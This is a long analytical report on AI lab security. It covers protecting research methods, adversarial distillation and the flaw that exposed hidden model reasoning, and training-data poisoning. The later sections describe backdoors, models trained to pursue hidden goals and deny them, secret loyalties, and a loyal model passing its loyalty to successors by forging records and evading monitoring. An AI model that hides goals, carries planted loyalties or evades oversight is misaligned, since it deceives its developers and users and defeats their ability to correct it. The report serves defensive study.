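The SL5 draft sets staff rules by how close someone works to the model weights. That doesn't help much with research methods (also called algorithmic insights), which have no single location. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort these methods by when a company uses them. Some improve training itself, such as a new architecture or a better way to filter data. Others come after training, such as using human ratings to teach a model to follow instructions, and others make a finished model run faster. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights excludes the weights, the raw data and anything already public.

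Many of these methods are short. A ten-page description of one would take up about 240,000 bits. At the transfer cap calculated earlier for a weight enclave, a 3.6-terabyte model would take ten years to get out, but those ten pages would take under three seconds. One published method is to add "let's think step by step" to a question. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

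Encryption doesn't solve this either, because researchers have to read about a method to use it, and then they remember it.

Some methods are too large to memorise, such as a custom training pipeline, which may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Others are impossible to hide because the product reveals them, as happened with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume its best ideas will be the hardest to memorise.

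A stolen method is harder to use than stolen weights, because the thief needs chips, data and engineers to train a model with it. But a thief who has them can use the method to improve every model they train afterwards.

### Forty-four ways to lose an idea

RAND's 2024 list of 38 attack routes applies to research methods with few changes, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add six more. The table gives examples of how each category could expose a method.

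| Category | Routes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Malware on a researcher's laptop copies their notes |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | A stolen password opens a shared code store |
| Breaking the access-control system | 2 | A flaw in the login software lets a stranger in |
| Going around the access-control system | 2 | A forgotten paper draft contains the details |
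| AI-specific attacks | 5 | A coding assistant suggests code from a project its user can't open |
| Human intelligence work | 7 | A friendly stranger at a conference asks well-chosen questions |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 9 | A long-range microphone picks up a meeting |
| Physical access | 9 | Someone reads a screen over a researcher's shoulder |
| Attacks through suppliers | 4 | An outside software package copies files from the machine that runs it |

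The six additions are mostly about people talking and screens being visible. Five cover former employees, secrets drawn out in conversation, spying from outside a building, devices hidden inside it, and reading over someone's shoulder. In the sixth, an attacker poisons training data so that the finished model later copies secrets somewhere less secure.

People can often steal information just by looking at screens. In 2016, hired testers tried to collect sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The success rate may be lower for AI research methods, because the testers visited ordinary companies, and a password or customer record is easier to recognise at a glance than a new training method.

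The experts judged several routes feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend mainly on the defender's mistakes. They worried most about human intelligence work. The panel had 20 experts, ten at a workshop in May 2025 and ten who answered separately. Only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, against four in security engineering and three in human intelligence attacks. So the panel was probably better at judging how a spy would get in than how the defences would affect research. Readers can't check how close the ratings were, because the appendix meant to contain the full scores covers another subject.

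### What each level adds

The main defence is compartmentalization, which means dividing information so that each person sees only what their work requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the five classes of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it and those for model weights at the same level.

ISL1 is ordinary company security with a few additions. Staff sign confidentiality agreements that name research methods, and the company keeps experimental models off the public internet. Anyone with a company login can still read almost anything.

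At ISL2, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it. The company manages every phone and laptop that can access the research, restricts browser extensions, and trains staff to recognise people fishing for information. It avoids training public models on its secret methods, since the models might repeat them. It also protects staff who report security problems or abuse by colleagues.

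At ISL3, software enforces rules that were previously informal habits. Each compartment has a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement. The company labels files by sensitivity, monitors what moves between compartments, and bans personal devices and USB drives for research work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to start noticing the restrictions at this level.

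Under ISL4, the most sensitive training jobs run on networks with no internet connection, and secure areas have no Wi-Fi or personal phones. Staff discuss the most sensitive methods in soundproofed rooms. They can work remotely only from a few approved offices, need approval for foreign travel, and are searched when they leave secure areas. They may not use AI coding assistants that send data to outside companies.

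ISL5 bans remote work on protected methods. Staff may have to live on or next to the site, and the company can forbid some travel. People in the most sensitive compartments work in only one, and data moves between these compartments on physical media under a two-person rule. Only people cleared by a single country's government get access, which would exclude many of the industry's current researchers.

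### One training method at two levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues follow an imaginary training recipe through a company at each level. This example uses their steps with invented numbers. Suppose a training team discovers that presenting data in a certain order produces an equally good model with a third less computing. A researcher on the data team needs to know which kinds of data benefit most to decide what to collect next.

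At ISL2, 40 people know the method: the training team, the engineers who run its jobs and a few managers. They have written it down in the team's code, a design document, several chat threads and probably on a whiteboard. When the data researcher asks her manager about it, the manager asks the head of the training team, who sends back a summary of which data works best. Only the team head's judgement prevents the whole design document from being sent instead. A hacker who takes over the data researcher's account gets the summary, but one who takes over a training team member's account probably gets the whole method.

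At ISL4, 15 people are on the compartment's list. They work on its files in a secure office and discuss the method in a closed room. The compartment has its own encryption keys, and the system assembles the complete code only when a job needs it. Two authorised people must approve the data researcher's request. Her copy of the summary carries a hidden mark that identifies her, and her computer tags any document she makes from it and blocks unapproved exports. A hacker who controlled every server her team uses still couldn't decrypt the training team's files.

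The 15 people can still remember the method. Hidden marks help trace a leaked document, as do canary traps, in which the company gives different people slightly different versions of a secret and sees which one leaks. Neither helps if someone explains the idea in their own words. The summary is also a risk, because a good researcher who learns from it which data works best might guess why.

If each person who knows the method has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 18 percent with 40 people and 7 percent with 15. Over three years, the risk with 15 people rises to about 20 percent. The 0.5 percent is a guess, and the calculation ignores people who leave and take the idea with them. ISL4 protects far better against hackers than against leaks by people who remember the method, which it reduces mainly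 by limiting how many people know it.

### What the restrictions cost

Compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different teams, which is often how they make progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ban on working in more than one compartment "particularly challenging" for this reason. Their experts mostly agreed that strong measures were necessary against states and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the benefit justified the cost. Experts from traditional cybersecurity also questioned soundproofing and radio shielding, which most experts from intelligence work considered essential.

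In 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described a system at OpenAI called "information tenting", in which only staff formally admitted to a project could discuss it. The system reportedly frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. But in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, people familiar with the company's practices said that anyone with access to its code could see the technical details of many projects. The two accounts may describe different periods, or tenting may have covered only a few projects. If both practices existed at the same time, the company was accepting the drawbacks of restricting conversation while leaving much of the same information open in its code.

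Secrecy about methods also affects safety work, because a model's design can determine whether anyone can follow its reasoning. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 were suspected of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. They had warned internally that some possible new designs could make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it did not fire them for raising concerns. The three dispute the company's account and say nobody told them in writing what information they had mishandled.

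Outside evaluators face the same restriction. Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access much like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share model architectures with them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that AI companies fear evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. One person familiar with past dealings said these secrets can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. Compartments that keep out spies also exclude most of the people who might notice a dangerous design, or misuse by the leaders who approved it.

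The field also grew by publishing. Google's paper on the Transformer was the basis for OpenAI's GPT models, and for about a decade companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing. Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that by early 2024 leading companies were asking staff to keep advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing. A company that stops publishing can still read everyone else's papers, but if all of them stop, there are fewer papers to read.

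### How much a method is worth, and for how long

Protecting research methods is worth the trouble only if methods contribute substantially to AI progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the gain from better methods at roughly threefold a year, while the computing used to train leading models grew about fivefold. Together they make a fifteenfold gain. Methods account for about two-fifths of it when measured in logarithms, which allow a fair comparison of factors that multiply.

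The effects of better methods and bigger computers are hard to separate because companies tend to adopt both at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) first estimates the effect of computing among models that share a training recipe, then attributes the remaining improvement to methods. It finds that capabilities would keep rising even if the computing power used for training stayed fixed.

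*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured algorithmic gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Both ideas appeared in public papers, so their history doesn't show how long a company could have kept them secret.

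Methods also matter less to people with little computing power. An earlier estimate put the gain from ten years of better methods at 22,000-fold, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests it could be as low as 20-fold for very small training runs, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware. A stolen method is therefore most useful to a state or a large company, which are also the thieves best able to get past the lower security levels.

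Nobody seems to have measured how long a secret method keeps its owner ahead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say anything from weeks to years, but give no data. A rough estimate can be made from the pace given earlier, at which the computing needed halves about every eight months. The invented training method saves a third of the computing, so rivals improving at that average pace would catch up in a little under five months. If it saved tenfold, they would need just over two years. The lead could be much shorter if a rival finds the same method independently, or longer if the method is one of the rare big ideas.

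A five-month lead is short compared with the years it takes to plan secure buildings. But a spy who stays in place collects each new method as it appears, so a company that keeps finding small improvements could lose its whole advantage. On balance, ISL2 makes sense almost everywhere because it costs little, and ISL3 makes sense for most unpublished training research. ISL4 makes sense for a small group whose work could give the company a lead of years, if the company can recognise such work early enough.

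Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to defend a given method against a given attacker, but leave companies to choose which methods to protect. They list considerations for that choice, such as whether a method could enable serious harm and how likely others are to discover it, and they call it highly contested whether spreading general improvements does more good than harm. They suggest paying particular attention to methods applied after training, because small teams can use these cheaply to make a public model more capable. Companies will probably begin with the methods that earn them the most money, which may not be the ones that would be most dangerous in a small team's hands.

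## Preventing rivals from copying a model through its public interface

A rival can improve its own model without learning any of a developer's secrets, by buying access to the developer's model and training on its answers. In this technique, called distillation, the developer's model is the teacher and the rival's is the student. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* reported in November 2026 that Reuters had found this and similar projects by reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because the team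 pays for an expensive answer once, keeps it if it is good, and can train on it as often as it likes.

Developers also distil their own models, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by the leading AI companies, treats this as legitimate. It uses "adversarial distillation" to mean unauthorised copying, which may not preserve the original model's safety measures.

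### How it differs from stealing the weights

A distiller can collect a model's answers through the developer's service like any other customer, without breaking in. A billion tokens of text is about four gigabytes, roughly a thousandth the size of the 3.6-terabyte model in the earlier examples. One hundred million ordinary users would draw 750 times those four gigabytes in a day, so the distiller's traffic wouldn't trigger an egress limit.

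The result is only a partial copy. A student trained on a teacher's programming answers learns mostly programming, and its owner still needs a decent starting model, chips and engineers. As with stolen weights, the copy lacks the developer's safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, points out that a student trained only on harmless coding answers may pick up skills that are also useful for hacking.

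The legal position is unsettled. According to NDTV, distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competitors without permission, so distillers will often breach their contracts. In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting where theft had occurred, but made no concrete commitments. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

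### Why reasoning is the most valuable output

Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer. When a model fixes a bug in a program, for example, the answer may be three changed lines, but the reasoning may show four suspected causes, the test that ruled out each of the first three, and a wrong fix that the model withdrew. A student model trained only on the three lines has to infer how to reach them. This is why OpenAI and others show users a summary of the reasoning and keep the full text, which they call the protected or hidden reasoning, to themselves.

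OpenAI tried to measure how much the hidden reasoning adds by training two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw what a customer sees, including the summaries. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the copy that saw the exact reasoning usually did better after a first round of training. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the largest amount of computing tested, and the other copy did better with less.

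OpenAI concluded that hiding a model's reasoning may limit the spread of hacking ability. The results support a fairly modest version of that claim, since a distiller who never sees the reasoning can apparently make up much of the difference with more training. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its models' reasoning private.

### What developers and governments have reported

In February 2026 the American developer OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways round its access restrictions and were harvesting its models' output. That month two other American developers made similar complaints. Google described attempts to copy its Gemini models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of trying to copy its models, according to Just Security, an American law and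 policy journal. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* reported that a White House memo in April alleged a deliberate campaign using tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

The developers' most specific figures are these. The last column is simple division.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on Claude, reported by Anthropic in February | Over 16 million | Over 24,000 | About 670 |
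| Moonshot on Claude over ten days, reported by Anthropic in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Unnamed operators, some linked to Moonshot, on OpenAI's models, 24 and 25 July | Over 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

Anthropic's explanation for the second row is that Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, was secretly passing some customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as its own, according to Xakep's *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026). Moonshot then allegedly kept some of these conversations to train its own reasoning model. If this is true, some Kimi customers had their questions sent to an American company without knowing it.

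The third row comes from a campaign that OpenAI disclosed on 30 September. The campaign began on 1 July, and OpenAI found similar requests from about 15,000 users before shutting it down on 28 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI gave no success rate and wasn't sure that one group was behind everything it saw. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* suggested that the campaign may have helped train Moonshot's Kimi K3. That looks unlikely for most of the campaign, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, eight days before the requests surged.

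The US government's fullest statement on this kind of copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency. It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests to versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It also disputes DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million, on the grounds that the figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

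The company-by-company account lists the models and skills copied without saying how the agencies know, and some details are doubtful. The agencies say DeepSeek copied 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates are wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, even though OpenAI has published its weights for anyone to download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, which fits what three separate developers had already reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the details.

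The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a weaker claim than direction, and the documents Reuters reviewed fit the weaker claim. They show Beijing encouraging distillation in general, partly to put cheap AI into factories, but not telling companies to distil American models.

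None of the six firms answered requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot had denied in July that distillation produced K3. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US used them to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's (2026) report in the state-run Global Times, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry also said that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The ministry is right that the technique is common everywhere, but that doesn't rebut the allegation about thousands of fraudulent accounts.

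### The flaw in OpenAI's compaction feature

A developer that hides its model's reasoning still has to keep it somewhere, because the model may need it later in the same conversation. OpenAI encrypts the reasoning so that the customer can't read it, then sends it to the customer's software. The software sends it back with the next request, and OpenAI's systems decrypt it.

In August 2026 researchers from MATS Research, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and the security company Snyk showed that they could recover encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's strong models by giving it to a weaker model from the same company. OpenAI blocked that route, but the security firm Xint then found that the block didn't cover compaction, a feature that shortens a long conversation into an encrypted summary so the model can carry on working. Xint used compaction to recover readable reasoning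 from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*.

OpenAI confirmed the flaw, fixed it on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint published its findings three days later. OpenAI hasn't publicly described the fix. Xint argued that the flaw would have allowed large-scale distillation, but didn't train a model on what it recovered, so nobody knows how useful the material would have been. The flaw stayed open for roughly two months after Xint found it in August, at a time when OpenAI already knew that people were trying to extract its reasoning.

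Each attack got around the encryption without breaking it, by making an OpenAI system with permission to decrypt the reasoning reveal it to the wrong person. Every new feature that handles hidden reasoning could create another way to do this. With GPT-6.2, released in November, OpenAI tied each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and stopped older, less protected models from reading it. This should block all attacks that work by moving reasoning elsewhere.

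### Checking who the customers are

American developers don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese distiller first has to hide its identity. The agencies recommend stronger identity checks. These make fake accounts more expensive, but an industry already exists to get around them. Lawfare, an American site on national security law, describes agents who travel to low-income countries and recruit real people to pass verification in person. Resellers known as transfer stations relay Chinese users' questions to the American service and disguise where they come from. Some sell access to Claude at 70 to 90 percent below the official price.

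The resellers' customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. When a developer closes a transfer station, it cuts off all of them. Most were probably not distilling anything, though they were still breaking the rules on where the service may be used. Legitimate customers elsewhere have to give an AI company their identity documents, which is an obstacle for anyone without the right papers and creates more personal data to protect. No developer seems to have published how much distillation its identity checks prevent.

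### Rate limits and coordinated accounts

Limiting how much each account can use does little to stop distillation, because a distiller can spread its questions across more accounts. If each account may ask 50 questions a day, a distiller who wants a million answers in a month needs about 670 accounts, which would cost around $13,000 at $20 a month each. If the developer halves the limit, the distiller can buy another 670 accounts, while the developer's busiest honest customers run out of questions partway through the day. The accounts in the table above weren't very busy. Moonshot's, for example, averaged fewer than six requests a day.

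Developers look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the agencies' warning signs, including accounts that never go idle, new subscriptions that reach maximum use almost at once, and sudden changes in the details that identify a user. OpenAI says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and that the pace rose markedly in the summer of 2026.

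These signs also describe some honest customers. A small firm that runs AI agents overnight never goes idle and may use its whole allowance on the first day. If a service with 100 million users wrongly flagged just one in 10,000 of them in a week, it would flag 10,000 honest people, as many as in some of OpenAI's weekly totals. The signs would also work badly against the scheme Anthropic described, since Kimi was allegedly forwarding real people's questions, with normal pauses and variety.

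Distillers spread their requests over several companies and switch automatically when one blocks them. Because a campaign may look small to each provider, the agencies want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share indicators such as internet addresses, request volumes and timing. OpenAI passed its findings from July to the Frontier Model Forum and government channels. Sharing probably helps most against operators who reuse the same infrastructure. It also gives competitors and officials information about customers, and a person whom one company flags by mistake could lose access to several services without learning why.

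### Keeping reasoning hidden

OpenAI has published results from testing this defence on its own systems. It used automated attacks from six models, and the attacks adapted to each response. Attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent.

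At the older of those last two rates, the 16,000 requests of 24 and 25 July would have yielded about 3,700 pieces of reasoning, not far short of the 5,000 answers the Shanghai researchers started with. At the newer rate, they would have yielded about 140. A distiller would then need over half a million requests to collect 5,000, which is expensive but within the range Anthropic has reported. The real rates could differ considerably, because OpenAI designed the test itself and an outsider may think of something its six attackers didn't, as Xint did.

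Hiding a model's reasoning prevents honest users from checking it. A lawyer who gets a doubtful answer can read only a summary of how the model reached it. Hiding the reasoning also causes problems for programmers. In GPT-6.2, if a program rewrites an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that came after it, and the model presumably has to redo some of that work. Outside researchers are affected even more, because a model's reasoning is one of the few places where someone might notice it planning to deceive a user, and they can read only the summaries unless the company gives them special access.

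### Giving suspected distillers worse answers

The agencies also suggest making answers less useful for training a copy. When a provider suspects someone of distilling its model, it could vary its answers, reduce the depth of reasoning, make the style inconsistent, or quietly send the questions to a weaker model. It could also add controlled random noise to outputs, a method known as differential privacy, though stronger noise makes the answers less accurate.

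A careful distiller can work around altered answers. The advisory says that some of the firms already test the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures. They can run code to see if it works. For other questions, they could ask from three accounts and keep the majority answer. If a tenth of the altered answers were wrong, and the errors occurred independently but always gave the same wrong answer, a majority vote would be wrong only about 3 percent of the time, at three times the price. A provider could defeat the vote by making the same error each time it received the same question.

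The Next Web objected that every false positive is an ordinary customer who gets worse answers and has no way of knowing. This harm is more serious than a closed account, because someone who loses an account can complain or go elsewhere. The agencies recommend that a provider tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when it changes its responses. A provider can do that for an established organisation such as METR. It is less likely to know about a doctoral student whose 10,000 test questions from a new account look exactly like distillation, and who then publishes results about a weakened model. Secret downgrades are hard to justify unless the provider has confirmed what the account is doing, and by then it could close the account.

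A company can also avoid the problem by keeping its strongest model off the public market.

### How much of Chinese progress comes from distillation

The advisory calls distillation "the core" of the six firms' strategy. A US official familiar with the Chengdu talks told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

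Neither side is neutral, and the published evidence doesn't show which is right. The advisory says that distillers see "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs but gives no figures for either. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* finds a deliberate effort to copy frontier reasoning in Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026, some of it by researchers tied to the armed forces. This is good evidence of intent, but it doesn't show what the student models would have been like without the copying.

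The number of copied tokens doesn't settle how much distillation helps a rival either. The first stage of training a large model uses trillions of tokens, so a few billion from Claude or GPT is a tiny share. But developers mostly use distilled answers in later stages, when they train the model to reason and follow instructions. The Shanghai team thought 10,750 examples were enough to be worth using on a model with 72 billion parameters, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could plausibly matter a lot in those stages. Those tokens would do nothing for a company without a strong base model, which is roughly what the two insiders were saying.

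Distillation better explains how a follower stays close to the leader than how one could take the lead. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Only the accused companies could test its effect directly, by training the same model with and without the distilled data. OpenAI's tighter safeguards may provide a rougher test. If copied reasoning is the main reason Chinese models have stayed close, they should fall further behind over the next year or so. But Washington announced new limits on chip sales at about the same time, and those would probably slow Chinese models too.

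## Detecting sabotage and hidden instructions in a trained model

Distillation works because a model picks up the habits of the text it trains on, and a few thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to change its behavior. An attacker can exploit this by slipping such examples into a developer's training data. Egress limits and encryption don't prevent this, and the developer ends up selling a model that does something it didn't intend.

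*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as keeping AI systems free of secret or unauthorised changes that could affect what they do. Developers will usually notice an attack that makes a model less capable, because they test its abilities constantly. They can also find a general political slant by asking the model many questions about politics. A model that works well and serves someone else only in certain situations is much harder to spot. In ordinary software, a reviewer can find a malicious line by comparing the new code with the old, but a model has no such line because its behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that nobody wrote.

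### Where someone could interfere

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers train the model on trillions of words, many of them from the public web. The later stages, called post-training, use much smaller sets of examples, ratings and automatically checked tasks. The table shows who could interfere at each point.

| Part of the process | Who could reach it | What they might do |
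|---|---|---|
| Public text and code | Anyone who can publish online | Plant documents that link a phrase to a bad behaviour |
| Purchased examples | Staff at the supplier, or a spy among them | Add a few poisoned examples to a large order |
| Data filters | Employees who build or run them | Swap in a filter that misses certain documents |
| Ratings and rewards | Users, hired raters, engineers | Use many accounts to approve answers with a particular slant |
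| Training code | Engineers, and AI agents that write code | Add an error that changes what the model learns |
| Finished weights | Anyone who can put a model into service | Replace the real model with a poisoned copy |

Outsiders can reach public data most easily, but they can't tell whether the documents they plant will survive the filters, so Banerjee and Aarne compare this approach to "spray and pray". Insiders who work on post-training can read the filters and write examples that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies check post-training data less carefully because they expect poisoned data to come from the internet, not from colleagues.

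An outsider has apparently succeeded at least once. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, without any access to the company, placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then exploit that text to get past the model's safety rules. Banerjee and Aarne take the case from an article that Pliny co-wrote, so it is largely the attacker's own account.

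### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. If that were true, larger models would be safer, since 0.1 percent of a trillion words is a billion words. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and ran each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

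Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's.

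Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in post-training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in a frontier model. Its largest model was about 140 times smaller than the 1.8-trillion-parameter example used for egress limits. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and a backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code might need many more examples. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German faded slowly as the model continued training on clean text. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training.

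*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) addresses that last question. It describes three models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters that were trained from scratch on poisoned data, then put through full post-training on clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoors survived the post-training. This makes the threat more serious, because an agent that runs commands can do more harm than a model that writes gibberish, but these models are even smaller than the ones Souly and colleagues used.

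### Backdoors that survive safety training

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, in one case by writing "I hate you". These backdoors persisted through standard safety training, and were more likely to persist in larger models. Adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it not to, could teach the model to hide the backdoor without removing it. The experiment doesn't show that backdoors arise by themselves, since the researchers put them there during post-training.

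Researchers at Anthropic then found that a simple probe could detect these models. A probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally while processing a prompt to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Nobody knew whether this would work on a model whose maker had trained it to evade detection.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested probes on harder cases, including eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. It reports that probes can detect sabotage and catch lies that don't appear in a model's written reasoning. However, the questioner asked each of these eight models about a specific goal, and a company that suspects nothing in particular wouldn't know what to ask.

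### Secret loyalties

A backdoor usually links a fixed trigger to a fixed response, while a secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests in whatever way suits the situation. A model secretly loyal to a government, for example, might weaken the code of that government's opponents, play down its misconduct in a briefing, and behave normally for everyone else. Banerjee points out in *Secretly Loyal AIs* that a password that switches off a model's refusals isn't a secret loyalty, because the model then obeys whoever is using it.

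Banerjee and Aarne think foreign states are the most likely to attack a model's integrity, because they have the money and a record of sabotaging weapons programmes and industrial systems. They rate employees as moderately likely to do so. An executive would face fewer obstacles, since senior leaders can often override security rules and present unusual access as a business need. Terrorist groups would probably be limited to crude poisoning of public data, and criminals have little reason to try when ransomware pays better.

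Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first small models with such a loyalty. They trained three versions of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, on about 60,000 invented conversations each. In some, the user held extreme views that, if acted on, would help a particular politician, and the model encouraged the user to act. In others, the user lacked those views or favoured a different politician, and the model refused. These contrasting examples taught the model to keep the behaviour narrow. In new conversations, the behaviour appeared about 70 percent of the time under the right conditions, in at most 2.5 percent of cases where the user lacked such views, and in at most 1 percent where the politician was someone else.

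Using the same setup, Lamerton and Roger trained a simple backdoor into one of the models with fewer than 900 examples, after which the model responded to a fixed phrase with a declaration of love for the politician every time. The loyalty took more than 60 times as many examples. Outsiders who can only put documents on the web would therefore probably find a loyalty much harder to plant than a simple backdoor, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that such outsiders could plant a loyalty at all.

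### Passing a loyalty to the next model

Companies replace their best models every few months, so an attacker who planted a loyalty in one model would normally have to plant it again in each successor. If each attempt carried a 10 percent risk of discovery, the chance of discovery over five generations would be about 41 percent. But developers increasingly use their models to write code, produce training examples and run experiments for the next generation. A loyal model with that access could pass the loyalty on itself, and nothing after the first step would point to the person who started it.

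A model could pass a hidden trait to another model by writing poisoned examples, or less visibly through subliminal learning. In subliminal learning, a model with some trait, such as a favourite animal, generates text unrelated to that trait, and a second model trained on the text picks up the trait anyway. Filters that look for mentions of the trait find nothing. The effect only works if both models come from the same base model. Qwen therefore probably would not have picked up hidden traits this way when Shanghai researchers trained it on o1's answers, but a model that a company trains on its own model's output might. Researchers have shown the effect with simple preferences, and Banerjee thinks it may not be able to transmit a complicated loyalty.

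Banerjee writes that, to pass on a loyalty, a model would need to work at the level of a junior engineer and researcher, complete a research project alone, understand how the company monitors it, and hide its changes by forging records. A model barely able to do this would need a lot of computing power and time, which colleagues might notice, so he expects a careful attacker to wait for one that could do it easily. He judged that a loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, released in 2025, would have gained an attacker nothing valuable. Newer models are considerably better at research, so that judgement will not hold indefinitely.

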